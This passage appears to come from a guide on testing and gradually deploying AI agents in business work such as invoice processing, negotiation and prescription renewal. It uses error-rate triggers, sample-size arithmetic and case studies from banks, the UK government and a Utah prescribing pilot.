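| 2 | Pay regular suppliers up to $500 | Six or more errors in a weekly random sample of 200 |
| 3 | Pay regular suppliers up to $5,000 | The same, or any wrong payment above $2,000 |

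Before adopting a trigger, the company should calculate how often it would give a false alarm and how quickly it would detect a real change. If the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, a weekly sample of 200 has about a 1.6% chance of containing six or more errors, so a trigger set at six would give a false alarm roughly once in 14 months. If the error rate rose to 4%, that trigger would have about an 81% chance of detecting the rise in the first week. A trigger set at three errors would detect it sooner, but would give a false alarm about one week in three.

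Any supervisor on duty should be able to send work back when a trigger is reached, without calling a meeting. Only the person who granted the agent's authority should be able to restore it. Nobody on the project team should be able to raise the limit from six errors to ten after a week with seven, which is roughly what the parties did in Queensland.

Going back one stage is enough for some faults, but if the agent may have paid the wrong suppliers, the company should stop all the agent's payments and recheck every case since the last good sample. It can also return to an earlier version of the agent if that version still works and doesn't have the same fault. It still needs people who can take over when the AI provider's service fails or every version makes the same mistake.

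Those people will inherit unfinished cases. If the agent has promised a supplier payment by Friday, the employee who takes over on Thursday has to know about the promise. The company needs a record of each open case that an employee can read in a minute or two. It can test these records by switching the agent off for a day every few months and timing how long staff take to pick up the work.

The number of staff to keep depends on how much of the work can wait during a failure. Suppose 250 invoices arrive each day and a clerk can process 25, so the company used to need ten clerks. If 40% of invoices are urgent, four clerks can process those 100 while the other 150 wait. After a five-day failure, 750 invoices would be waiting, which is awkward but manageable. With only two clerks, 50 urgent invoices would go unpaid every day.

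The clerks also have to stay in practice. Someone who only approves an agent's proposals may forget how to trace a missing delivery note. The company could give the clerks a random 10% of invoices to process from scratch, which is about one clerk's work each day. It could then also keep comparing their results with the agent's.

Before cutting staff, the company should measure how much work the remaining employees handle, including during a difficult period such as the end of the financial year. Miramichi's managers had a measured figure of 150 files but kept planning for 400. Each experienced clerk who leaves also shortens the time the company has to take the work back, so the person responsible for the fallback should have to approve every cut.

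## Taking an AI agent through the whole procedure

Few organisations have published enough about an AI agent trial for outsiders to judge the decision that followed. BNY, a large American bank, has an agent that drafts replies to clients who ask about unsettled payments, and a manager reviews each draft. The bank's open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026). The drop suggests the bank is closing cases faster, but it doesn't measure how often managers had to correct the drafts. Four other cases from 2025 and 2026 offer more detail, though each leaves out something important.

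### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to sort incoming calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but staff reported rising workloads, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

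The bank reversed the job cuts in August. It admitted that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the bank also conceded that workloads had increased. The bank let the affected staff choose whether to stay.

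Even the bank's own figure looks too small to justify 45 job cuts. At 38 hours a week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, so removing 2,000 calls would free that much time only if each call took about 51 minutes. At eight minutes a call, it would free about 267 hours, or seven jobs. The bank may have expected the bot to take over more calls later, in which case it based the cuts on a forecast.

A weekly count of calls is weak evidence because calls rise and fall for many reasons. The bank could have randomly sent half its callers to the bot and compared the staff time each group needed, including time spent on repeat calls. Public reports of the case don't give a trial length or agreement rate, or establish whether the bank ever ran the bot alongside its old process.

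*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that went through such a test. The agent first suggested actions, which staff accepted or corrected. It then completed some cases by itself and passed uncertain ones back to staff. The developers ran an A/B test, the software industry's term for a live split, with about 15,000 customers in each group. The agent reduced staff's active working time by 39% without lowering the quality of support.

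A test with groups of that size can still miss small changes in quality. If 4% of customers normally complained again, the test would reliably detect a rise to about 4.6% but would probably miss a rise to 4.2%.

### A public consultation sorted twice

The UK government's Incubator for AI built Consult, a tool that finds the main themes in public consultation responses and sorts each response under one or more of them. It works in several steps but doesn't pay, write to or refuse anyone, so it is easier to test than most agents.

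The Scottish Government used Consult for a consultation on regulating treatments such as lip fillers, with about 2,000 responses and six open questions. Because this was the tool's first live use, staff also reviewed every response themselves, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025).

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025, Digital Government Hub), the Incubator's own assessment, reports an F1 score of 0.76 for the agreement between Consult and the staff. If each had attached 100 theme labels, roughly 76 would have been the same. The evaluation judged the tool generally good at this work, and the differences hardly changed the ranking of the themes.

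Payroll errors that cancel out in the total still leave people with the wrong pay. Such errors matter less for Consult, because much of what the government wanted was the ranking of themes. If Consult wrongly puts 20 responses under a theme and wrongly leaves out 20 others, the theme's count is still right. The mistakes matter more when one of the misplaced responses contains a legal objection that nobody else raised.

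Accounts differ on how the human reviewers worked. BBC's *AI tool put to test sifting public views on botox and fillers* refers to a team of experts working in parallel, which suggests they sorted the responses from scratch. But Digital Government Hub gives a median review time of 23 seconds, which sounds more like people checking labels Consult had already attached. If so, the score probably overstates how well Consult did, because people tend to accept an answer they have just seen. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how closely two officials would agree.

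The UK government announced that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing every response, though they would still check the themes and look through the results. Some of these consultations attract hundreds of thousands of responses on quite different subjects. Officials could test with little work whether the Scottish result holds for each new consultation by sorting a random 300 of its responses before looking at Consult's labels.

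### Utah's prescription agent

In January 2026 Utah allowed the company Doctronic to try out an AI agent that renews prescriptions. A patient photographs the pill bottle or label, and the agent checks the prescription records and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

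The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes the stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic supported its application with a comparison on 500 past urgent-care cases. Its AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. But the comparison tested how well the AI handled new complaints, such as a cough. Renewing a prescription is a different job, which depends on noticing that a blood test is overdue or that a new medicine conflicts with the old one.

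Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. Out of 1,000 requests, that is about 65 renewals on which a doctor wanted more information and 87 unnecessary referrals. A combined agreement rate of 85% would hide the difference in harm, since an unnecessary referral takes some of a doctor's time but a bad renewal could injure a patient.

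A second doctor looked at the renewals that the first had questioned, and agreement rises to 97% if approval by either doctor counts. This recheck could only raise the figure, because no second doctor looked at the renewals the first had approved. The reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic and were judging decisions the agent had already made. The state has since started an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined because a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That is a good reason in the first stage but not in the later ones. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take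 over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the agent, but sets no threshold the agent must meet before the next stage. If 250 patients had no harmful renewals, the rule of three would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of harm is below about 1.2%.

The second stage could supply much better evidence, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of the cases, although the agreement requires it to check all of them. If a check of 100 patients found no errors, it would support an upper limit of 3% on the error rate, compared with 0.3% for a check of 1,000.

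Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it did, the doctors' agreement with the cautious version would be weak evidence about the renewals that only the new version approves. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a related worry from Michelle Mello of Stanford, that once a state has accepted a tool, its supplier may change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again.

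### Planning a test for an invoice agent

The following plan and its figures are invented. A company receives 4,000 supplier invoices a month. For each one, a clerk finds the order and the delivery record, chooses an account code, and decides whether to pay the invoice, hold it or query it. The company wants an agent to do this work.

Before the test, the finance director, who isn't on the project team, signs the go-live criteria. In a complete live run of 8,000 invoices, the agent must make fewer errors than the clerks and no harmful payment errors. The company defines a harmful payment error as paying the wrong supplier, paying an invoice twice or overpaying by more than $500. A random check of 300 cases in which the agent and the clerks agree must also find no errors.

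The team first adds an ordinary program that looks up every supplier, order number and discount in the company's records, because the agent may invent them. *Beyond LLM Wrappers* (2026), which describes 15 deployments of financial AI over about 11 months, reports that early pilots produced made-up invoice numbers, discounts and suppliers. Checking answers against company records appeared to help, although the systems were also improving in other ways.

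The team then replays three past months, or 12,000 invoices, including the end of the financial year. The year-end matters because an invoice that arrives on 8 January for a repair in December belongs in the old year's accounts, and an agent that goes by the invoice date will put it in the new year's. The team sets aside every invoice from a random third of the suppliers and corrects the agent's instructions using the rest. It then runs the agent on the set-aside invoices to see whether the corrections also work for suppliers the team hasn't studied.

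### Two live runs

The agent now processes the same incoming invoices as the clerks for two months, with its output withheld. An experienced bookkeeper uses the original documents to settle each difference between their answers, without knowing which answer came from the agent. After the first run, the team corrects the agent, repeats the replay and starts a second two-month run, counting from zero because the agent has changed.

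| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Results that differ | 320 | 160 |
| Agent wrong | 200 | 50 |
| Clerks wrong | 90 | 90 |
| Both acceptable | 30 | 20 |
| Agent's error rate, from the differences | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Clerks' error rate, from the differences | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the first run, the agent matched the clerks on 96% of invoices but made more than twice as many errors as they did, so it isn't ready. Suppose 120 of its 200 errors came from putting delivery charges in the wrong account and 60 from overlooking part deliveries. Correcting these two faults could then remove most of the errors.

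In the second run, the agent makes 50 errors and the clerks make 90. If the two were equally accurate and the errors independent, a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 1,000 runs. The company also finds 180 errors by its clerks over the two runs, which it has to correct whatever it decides about the agent.

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) made a similar comparison for software that chooses which home-care workers to contact about a job. A small model and the larger one already in use disagreed in 77 of 880 cases. A professional scheduler judged those 77 cases blind, along with 115 in which the models agreed. The scheduler sided with the small model in 48 of the disagreements and with the larger model in 29.

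The small model rejected far fewer suitable workers than the larger model, but it approved 27% of the workers the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 20% for the larger model. Comparing the two models' answers hadn't revealed this weakness. The invoice company should likewise count wrongful payments separately from invoices held for no reason, because an agent can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

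### Errors that the comparison missed

The agent and the clerks gave the same result on 7,840 invoices in the second run. The bookkeeper picks 300 of these at random and works out each result before seeing the one they gave.

The order matters because seeing the agent's verdict first can make people miss its errors. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) found that security analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, while analysts working without it missed 17%.

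If the bookkeeper finds no errors, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 7,840 agreements are wrong. That could still mean about 78 wrong invoices on top of the 50 errors it already knows the agent made, so the agent's true error rate could be as high as about 1.6%.

These hidden errors don't affect the comparison with the clerks, because the clerks made them too. The agent made 40 fewer errors than the clerks however many hidden errors there are. The hidden errors would matter if the company had required a total error rate below 1%, which allows 80 errors in 8,000 invoices. Since 50 have already been found, the agreements could contain no more than 30. To support that limit, the bookkeeper would have to check about 780 agreements without finding an error.

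None of the agent's 50 known errors was a harmful payment error. To extend this finding to all 8,000 invoices, the company needs evidence about the agreements that the bookkeeper didn't check. Its suppliers can provide some, because the company acted on the clerks' decisions, including those the agent agreed with. A supplier's monthly statement will normally show a credit if the company paid twice, or an unpaid bill if the money went to someone else.

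If the statements show no harmful payments among the agreements, 8,000 clean cases support an upper limit of about 0.04% on the rate of harmful payments. At 48,000 invoices a year, that would still allow up to 18 harmful payments. The limit depends on the cases being independent and on future invoices resembling these, but neither live run included a year-end.

The testing itself takes little time compared with processing the invoices. The bookkeeper spends 15 minutes on each of the 480 differences and 10 minutes on each of the 300 agreements, for a total of 170 hours, or about 21 working days. If a clerk handles 25 invoices a day, the company's invoices take 160 clerk-days every month.

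### From 5% of the invoices to all of them

The agent has met the criteria, so the finance director lets it settle 5% of the invoices. Each later increase needs another decision.

| Share of invoices | Invoices a month | What the bookkeeper checks | What sends work back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, for two months | 200 | All of them | Five errors in a month: withhold the agent's output again |
| 25%, for two months | 1,000 | A random 400 a month | Seven errors in a month's sample: return to 5% |
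| 100% | 4,000 | A random 400 a month | Seven errors in a month's sample: return to 25% |

A single harmful payment error at any stage stops all the agent's payments until someone finds the cause. During the first year-end, a clerk must approve everything the agent proposes, because the agent has been tested on year-end work only in the replay.

If the agent continues to get 0.6% of invoices wrong, the trigger at the 5% stage will give a false alarm about one month in 100. If the error rate returned to 2.5%, the trigger would have a 56% chance of detecting it in the first month. The later triggers would give a false alarm about one month in 70 but have an 87% chance of detecting the same increase. The sample doesn't have to grow when the agent takes on all 4,000 invoices, because the reliability of the estimate depends mainly on how many invoices the bookkeeper checks.

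The company should assign the agent all invoices from particular suppliers, rather than individual invoices. If a supplier sends the same bill twice and one copy goes to the agent and the other to a clerk, both may pay it.

The 400 invoices in the 5% stage are too few to improve the estimate of the error rate, but they test things the withheld runs could not, such as whether suppliers understand the agent's queries.

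If the finance director wants fewer errors, the company may be able to add human review instead of getting a better agent. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes judging an agent together with the points at which people step in, since organisations rarely need one to work unattended. Suppose 30 of the 50 remaining errors involve part deliveries, which make up 8% of invoices. If a clerk reviewed those 320 invoices a month and caught two-thirds of their errors, the overall error rate would fall from 0.6% to about 0.4%. The company would have to confirm this on new invoices, because it chose part deliveries after seeing where the errors were.

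### An agent that negotiates

Now suppose the company wants an agent to settle disputed invoices by email. An electrician bills $9,200 for 46 hours at $200 an hour, after agreeing to 40 hours. The clerk asks why, learns that the old wiring was unsafe, and settles for $8,600. The agent would have first offered $8,000 and asked for time sheets. Nobody knows how the electrician would have replied, so most of the plan no longer works.

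| Step | What happens with a negotiating agent |
|---|---|
| Replay and withheld live run | Both compare only the first message, because the supplier answered the clerk and not the agent |
| Settling the differences | The bookkeeper can check the facts and the arithmetic, but no document gives the correct settlement |
| Checking the agreements | The same opening offer may be a mistake by both, and the documents won't show it |
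| Limit on serious errors | It can cover broken rules, such as a false statement or an offer above the agent's limit, but not poor bargains |

The company can still replay old disputes to see whether the agent gets the hours right and stays within its limit. It can also have another AI model play the supplier and grade the results, but good grades in such a test may not predict good settlements. *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), written for the music service Spotify, concludes that offline tests can replace live ones only under strong assumptions, which are hard to verify and may stop being true.

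Checking the link between offline and live results also takes a lot of live data. In Schultzberg's example, the offline test explains 60% of the variation in live results, but noise makes it appear to explain only 24%. A company that tried five versions of its negotiator on a few dozen disputes each might wrongly conclude that its simulated supplier was useless.

The missing evidence has to come from a small supervised live trial. Suppose 80 invoices a month lead to disputes. The company randomly assigns half of the suppliers to the agent and half to the clerks. An employee approves each of the agent's messages before it goes out, and the agent may not concede more than $500. For both groups, the company records how much of the disputed amount it conceded, how long each dispute lasted and whether the supplier reopened it. It also records how often the employee rewrote the agent's messages.

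Disputes in which the employee rewrote a message must stay in the agent's group when the company compares settlements. These are probably the hardest disputes, so removing them would make the agent look better than it is.

Human review of this kind is already common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 74% of the teams surveyed relied on people to judge their agents' output. But the phishing experiment suggests that an employee who reads the agent's offer first may approve it too readily. The employee could therefore write down their own offer before seeing the agent's in a randomly chosen fifth of the disputes.

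The trial will quickly show whether the agent misstates facts, annoys suppliers or produces work that needs constant rewriting, but measuring how well it bargains will take much longer. Suppose the clerks concede 40% of the disputed amount on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 40 disputes in each group each month, a one-month trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 19 points or more. Detecting a difference of five points would take about 565 disputes in each group, or 14 months.

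Suppliers may also change their behaviour during those months. If the agent always splits the difference, the electrician who is owed $8,000 and bills $9,200 will get $8,600. Next time he may bill $10,400 and get $9,200. Each settlement would look like a normal compromise, so the company also has to track how many invoices each supplier disputes and how far its bills exceed the agreed price. Until it has that evidence, the company can let the agent draft messages while an employee decides what to concede.
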